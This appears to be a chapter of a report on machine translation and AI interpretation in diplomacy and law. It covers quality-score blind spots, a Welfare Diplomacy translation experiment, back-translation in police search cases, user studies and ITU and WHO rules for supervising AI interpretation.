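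Models seem to lean towards literal translation unless told otherwise. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this in translations of novels between five languages in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*. They also found that a model may know what a cultural expression means and still fail to translate it properly. Prompting for natural, culturally appropriate language made the translations more fluent, while prompting for the exact meaning made them more accurate. The exact-meaning prompt is usually preferable for a treaty text, and the natural-language prompt for a dinner toast.

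The brief also affects who is responsible for an error. If the deployer tells the software to adapt freely and it adds an apology, the deployer bears much of the responsibility for that apology. Keeping the brief with the recordings would let an investigator check whether the software followed instructions.

### Why a good quality score can hide a failure

In quality estimation, a program scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with. This could be useful at a live meeting, where no correct version exists. Both experiments used CometKiwi, a program related to COMET that uses the original sentence and its translation to predict the rating a person would give. It scores one sentence at a time, so it has no information about who is speaking to whom or what they want.

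Haznitrama and Oh sorted Gemini 3.1 Pro's 5,624 translations by their CometKiwi scores and compared them with the checklist results.

- In the top quarter, 10.7% of the translations met 60% or less of their requirements. That is about 150 sentences that an operator would have trusted.
- In the bottom quarter, 62% met at least 90% of their requirements. An operator who stopped every low-scoring sentence would have stopped about 870 good ones.

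Three other scoring methods gave similar results. The AI judge was stricter than human raters, so the true number of failures in the top quarter may be lower. The cold Korean sentence to Zhiya was one of the highly rated failures, scoring 0.895 out of 1 on CometKiwi.

These scores separate bad translation systems from good ones, but within a strong system's output they were almost unrelated to the checklist results. The scores therefore become less useful for finding a system's remaining mistakes as the system improves.

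Merx and colleagues found that another member of the COMET family often penalised the more suitable translation. In 21% to 50% of conversation and social media cases, the AI judge preferred the version with instructions while the COMET program preferred the one without. Human ratings of meaning can also fail to reflect suitability. One rater gave a Khmer translation 100 out of 100 for meaning but only 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

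A translation can also get a high quality score even though it mixes up the people in the text. Mohammed and colleagues translated 360 short English passages, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and asked native speakers to count the people mentioned. The model EuroLLM had the best or joint best quality score in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for Google's Gemma 3. In a typical mistake, a pronoun changed from "her" to "his", which seemed to introduce a second person. In a negotiation, a similar mistake could leave a delegation unsure which minister had made a promise.

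An organiser can test a scoring program before relying on it. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for such programs, includes one on modal verbs. It pairs correct English translations of German sentences, each containing "must", "may", "might" or "could", with faulty versions that delete the verb or replace it with a stronger or weaker one. A useful program should score the correct version clearly higher. An organiser could run a similar test with the three French renderings of the minister's offer. If all three get similar scores, the program is no guide to hedges. The score matters most to people who cannot read the translation themselves.

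### Negotiating through a translator in Welfare Diplomacy

The Amsterdam experiment, from June 2026, tested whether translation errors change what negotiators do. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe, exchange private messages and then move their armies and fleets simultaneously. They compete for supply centres, which support their forces. Welfare Diplomacy, a variant from 2023, rewards disarmament. Each winter a player earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. In one game, Turkey held four centres and kept three units, which gave it one point. With two units it would have earned two points but been easier to attack. Players who trust one another's promises to disarm can all do well.

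Copies of one AI model played all seven powers. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic, depending on the game. A translation model translated messages between the two groups, and recipients saw only the translations. Each game lasted four game years, with three phases a year and five rounds of messages in each phase. The researchers played five games with each combination of five translation models and three languages, for a total of 75.

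They recorded the players' welfare points and measured poor coordination by the number of orders that failed, for example because two armies tried to enter the same territory, and by the average number of territories that several units contested. Games with real messages went better than games with no messages or random ones, so communication did help the AI players.

The table shows how four kinds of change in translation correlated with the quality score and with coordination. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and a positive number means two things tend to rise together. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

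| Change in translation | Times it occurred | Correlation with quality score | With failed orders | With contested territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added preface, such as "Sure, here is the translation" | 2,142 | −0.93* | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Altered abbreviation | 2,216 | −0.45* | 0.32* | 0.28 |
| "Disarmament" became "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32* | 0.34* |
| More formal wording | 323 | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

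The quality score fell sharply when a model added a harmless preface, but it was almost unrelated to whether the translation reversed the most important word in the game. One player wrote in English that it looked forward to joint efforts "toward welfare and disarmament". In the Arabic version, "disarmament" became "armament".

A correlation of 0.32 is modest. Squaring it gives about 0.10, so the number of disarmament errors statistically accounts for about a tenth of the variation in failed orders between games. The errors were also rare, averaging fewer than one per game. Poor translation went with clumsier coordination, but total welfare hardly changed from one translator to another.

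Mohammed and colleagues stress that their correlations do not prove causation. The language of the game could explain the link, since coordination tended to be worse when messages passed between English and Arabic or French than when everyone shared a language. If most of the disarmament errors occurred in Arabic games, something else about Arabic translation could have caused the failed orders. A more convincing test would replay the same game with and without the error.

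More formal wording was associated with fewer failed orders and higher welfare. Taken alone, a correlation of 0.27 across 75 games would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the researchers tested 35 such relationships, and this one was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It also appeared only in games with German, where coordination was better than in the games without translation.

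Another problem is how they measured formality. They searched the messages for phrases from an informal list, which includes "cool", "no worries" and "deal!", and a formal list, which includes "peaceful coexistence", "mutual trust" and "non-aggression pact". The formal phrases are also more peaceful, so the result may mean only that players who talked about peace got on better.

### Who could have caught "armament"

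No player in the game could have seen the error directly, because the sender saw only its English message and the recipient saw only the Arabic. A recipient who remembered the sender's earlier promises might have found "welfare and armament" odd and asked about it. An operator would not have spotted the error from the quality score.

The researchers found the 46 cases by searching the messages automatically, and an operator could run a similar search during a meeting. A glossary entry for "disarmament" would probably have prevented most of them. The translation models were told only to translate the text and add nothing else. Mohammed and colleagues deliberately gave them no information about the game, to isolate the effect of translation quality, so a properly briefed system might have made fewer such errors.

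The translation models were small ones that anyone can download, and the weakest, Llama 2, dates from 2023. The largest commercial systems would probably confuse "disarmament" with its opposite less often. The KAIST study included commercial systems, but it relied on film dialogue, much of which had already passed through a third language. Many of the models had probably been trained on the same subtitles. Both experiments left out tone of voice, which can make a polite sentence sound like a threat.

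Simulated negotiators may not react as people do. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), AI buyers and sellers bargained over things like cars, phones and housing. They reached agreement in 52.5% of the negotiations in English and 77.3% of those in Korean. If changing the language can shift the agreement rate by about 25 points, the players as well as the translator may cause some of the differences between games in Arabic, French and German. Mohammed and colleagues partly allowed for this by also running games in which everyone used the same language.

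## Back-translation: a police search and later tests

In September 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish on the screen meant something closer to "Can I look for the car?" The trooper knew no Spanish and could not see the mistake. It came out in court, where Google Translate turned the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car", and the judge excluded 14 pounds of drugs from the evidence. Translating a translation back into the original language to see whether the meaning survived is called back-translation. It is the obvious check for people who cannot read a translation, and in experiments it has helped them catch serious errors. But it can also make a wrong translation look right or a right one look wrong.

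### The traffic stop in Kansas

According to the US District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), Trooper Ryan Wolting pulled Cruz-Zamora over on Interstate 70 at about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017 because his car's registration was suspended. Wolting typed questions in English on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish translation on the screen and answered aloud. Wolting gave him a warning and said "Adios", but then asked more questions. By his own account, Wolting typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. Cruz-Zamora said, "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Cruz-Zamora stood by the road while Wolting searched the car and found methamphetamine and cocaine.

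Google Translate's version of the question was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The English verb "search" applies both to police searching a car and to a driver searching for lost keys. Spanish usually has *registrar* for the first and *buscar* for the second, and the translation used the wrong one. "Can I find the car" is not an exact translation of the Spanish either, but it is odd enough to show an English speaker that something went wrong.

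Two professional interpreters testified, and one, Sara Gardner, counted nine times when the driver said he did not understand. Just before the supposed consent, he said something in Spanish about the front of the car "because I'm going to look for it", perhaps reading from the screen, and then told Wolting that he did not understand. Wolting typed again, and the driver's next answer was the "yes".

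American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the government must prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". It could not do so here, partly because nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed or what the program displayed. The patrol car's camera had recorded only the answers. Even "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" was reconstructed from Wolting's memory of what he had typed.

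Prosecutors also argued that Wolting had relied on the software in good faith, and that someone who didn't speak Spanish could not have checked a human interpreter either. Judge Carlos Murguia rejected this. He thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when more reliable translation was available. The year before, a Texas judge had accepted a good-faith argument in a case involving nearly the same Spanish words, but there the officer had first asked in English, and the driver had opened the trunk.

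The prosecution bore the consequences by losing its evidence. Wolting chose the tool, but his employer was also partly responsible. He testified that his department had no policy against using Google Translate, and he had not known he could call on a live translator.

### Two cases that back-translation would not have caught

In December 2018, Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on a Pennsylvania highway. The two men passed Hoy's phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. If either paused mid-sentence, the program stopped recording and began to translate. Some long answers in Spanish produced no English, and others produced nonsense, such as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". Hoy had a Spanish consent form in his car but did not use it. He asked through the phone whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí", and Hoy pointed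 to a duffel bag, which contained marijuana.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021), the state's Superior Court upheld the suppression of the evidence, after withdrawing an earlier panel's opposite decision and rehearing the case. Dubow pointed to the unused form, the cold roadside where Carmenates had to stand, and above all the word "see", when Hoy could have said "search" or "look inside". If the software translated "see" correctly, as it may have, a back-translation would have returned "see" and Hoy would have found nothing wrong. Back-translation compares a translation with the original wording, so it cannot find a fault in the original.

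Judges do not always suppress such evidence. In October 2021 another Pennsylvania judge found Google Translate inadequate in a similar stop but let prosecutors use the fentanyl police had found, according to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*.

The Facebook arrest discussed earlier shows a different limit. The Palestinian builder had posted his Arabic greeting with a photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that the officers also took account of the bulldozer, because attackers had used such vehicles before. They discovered the mistake only while questioning him.

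Back-translation helps people who know the original language. It would not have helped the officers, who would have had to compare two Arabic texts. People who know only the language of the translation need someone who can read the original. The police had only to show the post to an Arabic speaker.

In a statement to Gizmodo, a Facebook engineering manager apologised to the man and his family for the mistranslation, but it was the officers who decided to arrest him.

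### How back-translation works and how it fails

A careful back-translation has three steps:

1. A translator or program puts the original into the other language.
2. A different translator or program, without access to the original, translates the result back.
3. Someone who knows the original language compares the two versions and queries any difference in meaning.

A back-translation will rarely match the original wording, and it does not need to. Somers (2005) points out that even two human translators could not be expected to reproduce the original word for word.

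Translating a wrong translation back can reproduce the original text. Somers put the English idiom "tit for tat" through Babelfish, an early online translator, and got the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*. The program had taken "tit" to be the bird and left "tat" as it was. When translated back, the phrase became "tit for tat" again. Older systems often copied words in this way, and *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) attributes much of the method's poor reputation to copying, which newer systems do not do.

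The same thing can happen without any copying. Suppose a minister says, "Inspections ought to begin in March," which is a recommendation.

- **French translation:** *Les inspections doivent commencer en mars.* Most French readers would understand that inspections must begin in March.
- **Back-translation:** "Inspections ought to begin in March."

The minister sees the original sentence again and approves a text that has turned a recommendation into an obligation. *Devraient* instead of *doivent* would have kept it a recommendation. The example is realistic because the International Court's Statute pairs "ought" with *doivent* in the article the judges interpreted in the LaGrand case. A program may also hide a mistake by choosing the most plausible English when it translates the text back. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual manuals for farm machinery, warns that back-translation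 can recover the original content in this way.

Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. If the minister says "We ask for two more weeks", *Nous demandons deux semaines de plus* is a correct French version, but a poor program could translate it back as "We demand two more weeks". The minister may then have a good sentence rewritten, perhaps as a weaker one. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models that relies on back-translation, acknowledges both problems and adds that errors in the translation and the back-translation may cancel out.

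Back-translation can also hide problems with tone. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) note in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that awkward phrasing or the wrong degree of formality can disappear when a text is translated back. An English speaker would not learn from a back-translation that the Korean was too cold, and automatic quality scores can miss it too.

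Skorobogat and colleagues nevertheless found the method useful for comparing models. Their back-translation scores ranked six models almost exactly as users of a public comparison site did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence for using back-translation to choose a system, but it does not show a minister whether a particular sentence is right.

Results vary greatly by language. Skorobogat and colleagues also sent 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back, and had an AI model judge the results. On chains of well-resourced languages, such as Japanese, German and Persian, 97% of the best system's texts passed. On chains that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic and Quechua, 59% of the best system's texts passed, and 32% of the next best system's. Four languages in a row is a harsher test than one, but a garbled back-translation from Amharic would still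 leave a delegation unsure whether the error came from translating into Amharic or back out of it.

### Whether people can judge a translation they cannot read

An early experiment with 52 people was discouraging. According to *INVAR-Agri*, back-translation made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested back-translation in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google Translate's Chinese version of hospital discharge instructions. The physicians judged 28 sentences without help and then again with one of two aids. Thirty-five saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality estimation program, such as "retains most of the meaning". Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate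 and how dangerous the errors were.

The table gives four of the sentences, all with errors in the Chinese, and the share of physicians who made the right decision.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk to the patient | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
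| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better at exposing the dangerous errors, although most physicians still missed the one about painkillers. The quality program had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the original.

The result was different over all 28 sentences. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, with a maximum of 100. The quality labels raised it from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. Physicians who saw labels were better at accepting good translations, and those who saw back-translations were better at stopping bad ones. In a negotiation, a false alarm delays the talks by a few minutes, but a missed error may become a concession. This favours back-translation if someone who knows both languages is available to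 check the alarms. The programs have since improved, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested newer aids on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, half of them good enough to share and half in need of a bilingual reviewer. They decided whether to share each translation, first without help and then with one of four aids.

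| Aid | What the participant saw | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | Questions about the original, answered from both the original and the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | The Spanish put back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| AI explanation | A short assessment of the translation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | Suspect Spanish words marked in colour | 64.7% | 10.0% |

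All the aids except the highlights led to significantly better decisions. The highlights' failure is unsurprising, since they marked words the participants could not read. The difference between question tables and back-translation was small enough to be due to chance.

Question tables direct attention to facts. For the earlier example, a program might ask, "Can the delegation accept inspections before March?" If the answer is "no" in the original and "yes" in the back-translation, the mismatch is hard to overlook, whereas a tired reader might not notice a dropped "not" in a paragraph. But the second answer comes from the back-translation, so the table can miss the same errors. If *doivent* comes back as "ought to", both answers will be "ought to".

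Even with the best aid, participants got nearly a quarter of the decisions wrong, compared with half if they had guessed. Except for those who read AI explanations, participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The researchers used artificial errors, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Speech is harder to check because the listener has no written original. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people listened to French recordings and read a machine's English translation. A program then answered a question using the translation. Participants could give up points to have a sentence professionally retranslated, and they lost points if the program answered wrongly. Some saw a French transcript, some saw highlighted errors, and some had no aid.

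Participants were most accurate with highlights, at 70%, compared with 68% with transcripts and 65% with no aid. But they also had the lowest final score with highlights, because they chose to retranslate almost anything highlighted and each retranslation reduced their score. The highlighting program had worked from a correct transcript, which no program would have at a live meeting, so highlights there would probably be worse.

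Practice helped people who had some French, but those with only basic French did not learn to predict where the system would fail, and they increasingly asked for retranslations they did not need. All groups found awkward or incomplete English the easiest sign of an error, but that sign is little help when a sentence is fluent and has the wrong meaning. A delegate who knows none of the speaker's language will probably not learn to spot errors just by using the software for longer.

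### A second system and a bilingual reviewer

Another check is to run the original through a different translation program and compare the results. In practice the programs' errors are related, so both are wrong on the same sentence more often than they would be by chance. If their errors were unrelated, two programs that each got one sentence in 20 wrong would both be wrong on only one sentence in 400. Four of the five systems in Ding's interview test mistook "march" for the month, so comparing those four would not have revealed the error.

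Facebook's Hebrew translation, "attack them", agreed with its English one, "hurt them", but both came from the same company's software. A reader of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) tried the Arabic in Google Translate and got "Become them". That was also wrong, but its disagreement with Facebook's translations would have been a reason to ask an Arabic speaker.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compares back-translation with a score that combines how unusual a passage is with comparisons among several translations, using 3,000 passages translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A reviewer with time to check only a fifth of the passages would have found 67.1% of the major errors using back-translation and 71.0% using the score. The two methods mostly found the same errors, and using them together raised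 the figure only to 72.5%. Both are far better than checking passages at random, which would find about 20%, but each misses more than a quarter of the major errors.

A bilingual reviewer can catch problems in the translation itself, such as *doivent*, a cold Korean ending or an ambiguous "see". In Kansas, the interpreters could explain why the Spanish misled the driver, which was not clear from the back-translation alone. But reviewers do not always agree. The five bilingual people who judged the Spanish translations for Ki and colleagues reached only moderate agreement on which were safe to share. A reviewer also has to be someone other than the translator, unlike Yosef, who checked his own Amharic version of the Treaty of Wuchale.

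### Checks for texts, consecutive talks and simultaneous speech

Governments have time to run every check on a text they will sign. A translator who has not seen the original can produce the back-translation, a second program can flag differences, and bilingual lawyers from each side can read the versions together. The lawyers should make the final decision, since a back-translation that matches the original proves little about a verb like *doivent*. Back-translation is most useful here for helping a minister who cannot read the other version ask specific questions about it.

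In a consecutive exchange, the software could show the speaker a back-translation before the other side hears anything. This would add several seconds to each turn, which may be acceptable for an offer or a date but would be tedious for small talk. It could also catch speech recognition errors, which occur in the first step of a cascade. If the software transcribes "We can't accept inspections before March" as "We can accept", the back-translation will say "We can accept", and the speaker will notice. A program that compared the back-translation with the transcript would miss the error because it appears in both, so the comparison has to be with what the speaker meant to say. The speaker's approval still would not cover tone or a later mistake by the synthetic voice.

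Back-translation is impractical during simultaneous interpreting. Live systems already trail the speaker by several seconds, a return translation would add to the delay, and a minister who is still talking cannot read it. The practical check is a bilingual listener who can interrupt, helped by automatic alerts for agreed terms such as "disarmament" (the next section covers staffing). The listener should hear the original as well as read the transcript. In the study by Han and colleagues, fluent French speakers did worse with a transcript than without one, possibly because they listened less, though each group had only five people.

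Back-translation can still be useful after a simultaneous session. Staff could translate the recorded output back into the speaker's language that evening and have the speaker's delegation read it, much as Soviet and American negotiators once exchanged translations of their statements. In every setting, the deployer should keep the original words, the translation and any back-translation together, to avoid the gap in the Kansas case, where the court had the driver's "yes" on tape but no record of the question.

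## The rules of ITU and WHO for AI interpretation at meetings

Two United Nations agencies have published rules on when software may interpret their meetings. ITU, the telecommunications agency, decides by type of meeting and does not allow AI interpretation in its governing bodies or technical meetings. WHO at first allowed it only in meetings among its own staff. Since January 2026, WHO has also allowed AI interpretation in meetings with outside participants, provided that its language staff have approved the tool and someone supervises it. But WHO acknowledges that nobody can review simultaneous output, so it is unclear what the supervisor is supposed to do. These internal rules matter more because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits.

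### ITU's list of meetings

ITU hires professional interpreters for a fixed list of conferences, assemblies and meetings, and has no interpretation budget for any others. In April 2023 it began trying AI interpretation at some meetings outside that list. It used Wordly at two events that month, then Interprefy at a retreat before that year's session of the Council, its governing body between major conferences, and at the AI for Good summits of 2023 and 2024. ITU had no formal method for assessing the results and relied on delegates' comments.

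In January 2024, the ITU Council's working group on languages asked the secretariat to report on AI interpretation (ITU, *Four-Year Report of the Council Working Group on Languages*, 2026). The group tried the technology at its own meeting in February 2025 and liked it. It recommended further tests, including in study groups, where ITU's members draft technical standards (ITU, *Outcomes of the 16th Meeting of the CWG-LANG*, 2025).

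The secretariat's report, which went to the Council in May 2025, was more cautious. It proposed to test AI interpretation only in these meetings:

- meetings where speakers address the room, with little dialogue
- informal meetings, such as workshops and internal meetings with few delegates
- regional meetings, which often come at short notice and use at most three languages
- round-table events with several tables, where human interpreters would be impractical or too expensive
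- working groups that take no decisions and would otherwise have no interpretation

The first type suits the software because it does best on prepared speech. The last type is the hardest to apply, because a group that takes no decisions may still settle the wording that a later meeting adopts. For example, ITU's own languages group tried out AI captions and interpretation throughout a January 2026 meeting at which it also agreed changes to three resolutions for the Council to consider.

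At the seventeenth meeting, some delegates noted improvements in AI interpretation but warned that its quality was not good enough for formal meetings or for ITU's technical vocabulary. According to ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (2026), the secretariat agreed that governing bodies and technical meetings should not use the software, and said it was testing only in informal groups. The tests exclude the study groups that delegates had wanted to include a year earlier. In March the chair repeated the delegates' warning to the Council in ITU's *Report on the Outcomes of the 17th Meeting* (2026).

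The main strength of ITU's rule is that an organiser can apply it without judging the software. Its weakness is that a meeting can change purpose, for example when a workshop turns into bargaining over a joint statement. The rule would be safer if the chair then had to bring in an interpreter or postpone the bargaining.

### WHO's move to supervised use

In 2025 WHO's guidance limited AI interpretation to internal meetings of its own staff. After their test that year, WHO's interpreters supported this limit.

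The current rules are short entries on WHO's AI guidance site, dated 19 January 2026. In *External facing* (Pujari, 2026), the entry for meetings with outside participants allows AI interpretation "with supervision and editing" under an enterprise agreement, a contract between WHO and the vendor. It refers the host to WHO's Chief Interpreter and forbids any tool that WHO's language group has not tested and approved.

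For staff meetings, *Internal facing* (Pujari, 2026) asks for an enterprise agreement and a disclaimer, which the host can announce, post in the chat or put in the invitation. The wording is inconsistent, since hosts "can" add the disclaimer in one line but are forbidden to leave it out in another. The interpreters had recommended that someone who knows the languages be present, but the entry does not require this.

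The table compares how the two agencies' rules apply to different meetings, as written.

| Meeting | ITU | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | No AI interpretation | Approved tool with supervision |
| Technical meeting with delegates | No AI interpretation | Approved tool with supervision |
| Informal workshop with delegates | Testing allowed | Approved tool with supervision |
| Staff only | Testing allowed | Allowed with a disclaimer |

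Under its rules, WHO could use software at a negotiating session where ITU would not, though the Chief Interpreter could refuse. The rule's best feature is that it names this office, so a host knows whom to ask before a meeting and a delegation knows whom to ask afterwards. But the entry does not set a maximum error rate for approved tools, specify how many supervisors a meeting needs, or give any of them the right to interrupt.

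The entry also contradicts itself. It requires supervision and editing, but says that the "simultaneous nature" of AI interpretation prevents human review. WHO's rule for written translation avoids this problem. *External facing*, another entry (Pujari, 2026), requires WHO's translation team to review and approve the text of official documents and publications. The team can hold a document back until it is right, which is impossible with interpretation that delegates hear live.

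The two statements are compatible if supervision means noticing a mistake and correcting it after delegates have heard it. "Editing" is harder to explain, because a supervisor can edit captions or a transcript afterwards but can edit the speech itself only if the speaker stops and waits. WHO should say which kind of editing it means. Otherwise, a host who edits the transcript the next morning could claim to have followed the rule.

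A UN General Assembly resolution of September 2026 uses similarly broad language. According to Andorra's representative, who introduced it, the resolution encourages the use of machine translation and AI drafting tools "under appropriate human oversight". Such oversight is easier to arrange for documents than for live speech.

### What a supervisor can do

The most direct form of supervision is a bilingual monitor, who listens to both the speaker and the software and interrupts when they differ. The other side's interpreter does this job at a meeting between two leaders. It works well for two languages but becomes expensive with more. A meeting in six languages has 30 directions of interpretation. One monitor per output language would mean six people, each of whom understands all six languages. A monitor who relied on the software's English to follow a Chinese speaker would miss any error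 that was already in the English.

The software also needs an operator. ITU found that automatic detection of the speaker's language was still a problem, so someone had to follow the discussion and enter the next language. A meeting organiser might count this person as the human supervisor, but the operator cannot check the meaning of every sentence while watching for the next speaker.

Delay makes monitoring harder. The software that WHO tested sometimes trailed the speaker by more than 32 seconds. At 110 words a minute, a 32-second delay is about 59 words, or roughly three sentences. By the time the monitor hears a mistake, the speaker has moved on, so the monitor has to remember the original and tell the room which sentence was wrong.

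A human interpreter on standby can take over if the software fails. The interpreter needs a working microphone, the documents and a clear signal for when to start, such as ten seconds of silence from the software or a request from any delegation. The interpreter must also have been following the discussion, so the organiser has to pay for the whole session even if the software never fails. The chair should stop the speaker when the interpreter takes over. Otherwise the interpreter will begin with the current sentence while the software still has half a minute of speech to deliver, and delegates will either hear two voices or miss that part of the speech.

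Consecutive mode removes the contradiction in WHO's rule. The speaker pauses after a few sentences, and a bilingual reviewer checks and corrects the translation before the synthetic voice reads it aloud. Delegates who need other languages can listen to their versions at the same time through earphones if each version has its own reviewer. A session would take about twice as long, which would be too slow for a day of opening statements but reasonable for the half hour in which two delegations settle a number and a date.

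The last safeguard before an agreement is to confirm the agreed points aloud. If the chair reads them out and the same software interprets them, it may repeat its earlier mistake. It is safer to ask each delegation to state in its own words what it has accepted. In the earlier example, the software mistook "We can't accept inspections before March" for "We can accept". Asked to restate the point, the same delegation might say "No inspections until 1 March", which avoids the word the software got wrong. A bilingual official should then write the point down in both languages and show it to both sides.

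Reading back can catch errors only in the points that people think they have agreed. If the AI renders an offer as a refusal, the delegation hearing it may drop the subject, and the point will not be read back.

### How many errors a monitor misses

One monitor may not be enough. Suppose delegates speak for an hour at 110 words a minute, the software makes a serious error in 2% of segments, and the monitor catches 80% of those errors. Serious errors would then go uncaught in 0.4% of segments.

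1. Sixty minutes at 110 words a minute is 6,600 words.
2. At 20 words a segment, that makes 330 segments.
3. Two per cent of 330 is 6.6 serious errors.
4. The monitor catches 80% of them, or about 5.3, and misses about 1.3.

If the errors fall at random, the monitor has a 73% chance of missing at least one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Serious errors | Errors missed | Chance of missing at least one |
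|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.6 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 185 words a minute, the fastest speech in WHO's test | 11.1 | 2.2 | 89% |
| Serious errors in 0.5% of segments | 1.7 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Monitor catches 50% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 96% |
| Monitor catches 95% | 6.6 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Six hours of speech | 39.6 | 7.9 | Over 99% |

Cutting the software's error rate from 2% to 0.5% has the same effect as raising the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 95%, because each cuts the missed errors to a quarter. But if the software makes too many errors, a monitor will still miss many of them. In WHO's test, the interpretations into English contained 46 reputational risks in about 42 minutes of speech, or about 66 an hour. A monitor who caught 80% of them would still miss about 13 an hour.

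The 80% is an assumption. A monitor would probably catch fewer of the fluent errors, such as "to about 70%" for "by about 70%", so the missed errors would be more dangerous than average. A second monitor would cut missed errors to about 0.3 an hour if the two monitors' misses were independent. But two people who know the same languages and get tired at the same time would probably miss many of the same errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

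Interruptions also slow the meeting. If the monitor wrongly objects to 1% of the correct segments, that adds about three false alarms to the five real corrections, and the meeting stops about every seven minutes. A monitor who thinks this is too often may start letting doubtful sentences pass. The organiser can reduce the pressure by agreeing beforehand that the monitor will interrupt only for suspected errors in numbers, dates, names, negations and conditions, and note any others for later.

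The same arithmetic applies to ITU's quality check, in which its language staff and the organising department evaluate 15 minutes of each test meeting live. With the original assumptions, 15 minutes contain fewer than two serious errors on average, and about one check in five would find none. An organiser could then conclude that the software made no serious errors when it was making six or seven an hour. Pooling results from many meetings would give a much better estimate.

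### Recordings, transcripts and the official record

International organisations have long protected themselves against interpreters' errors by giving legal weight only to the speaker's own words. Under the UN's *Disclaimer concerning simultaneous interpretation*, only the original speech is authentic, and it prevails if the interpretation differs. The European Commission's *Interpretation Disclaimer* treats interpretation as an aid to communication and states that the Commission cannot be responsible for the accuracy of the service because of possible problems with IT connections.

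These disclaimers establish which version is authentic, for both human interpreters and software, but they don't help a delegate notice a mistake. A minister who is wrongly told that the other side has accepted inspections may still act on it that afternoon.

To use the rule, a delegation must be able to compare the original with the interpretation, so the organiser must record both. Some organisers already publish such recordings. ITU's archive for its *Ambassadors' Information Meeting* (2013), for example, offers the floor audio and separate English and French channels. At a meeting with AI interpretation, the organiser should also keep the software's transcript, because WHO found that it could differ from the synthetic speech.

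An automatic transcript is not an official record. In September 2025 a UN committee of 21 member states recommended a resolution stressing that verbatim and summary records "remain the only official records" of meetings of UN bodies, according to the *Report of the Committee on Conferences for 2025* (2025). The UN publishes automatic transcripts with a notice that they are unofficial.

In the UN's *General Assembly*, the automatic transcript of a meeting on 4 September 2026, Andorra's representative appears to cite a single resolution, but its number is 79/232 in one sentence and 79/237 a few sentences later. A reader cannot tell whether the speaker, an interpreter or the software made the mistake. According to a notice, the audio no longer matches the transcript because someone shortened the recording from 50 minutes to 30. Anyone who needs to prove what a delegate said should keep an unedited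 copy of the recording.

Official records can take a long time to appear. Verbatim reports of meetings at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another UN agency, used to take between one and six months, according to Slator's *How WIPO Fully Automated Transcription and Translation*. WIPO announced in 2023 that it had developed automatic transcripts and translations instead. A flawed transcript that a delegation can read the same evening may do more to correct a misunderstanding than a perfect one that arrives after the next round of talks.

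Machine translations of documents and web pages usually have the same unofficial status. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, labels its AI translations into Spanish and French and treats the English version as official, according to its *Use of artificial intelligence on this website*. ITU publishes most machine-translated web pages without a human check, unless the staff responsible for a page ask for one. In January 2026, delegates pointed out important errors in Chinese and in Russian abbreviations. ITU can correct such an error across its whole website at once, but it cannot do this for an interpreted sentence that delegates have already heard and acted on.

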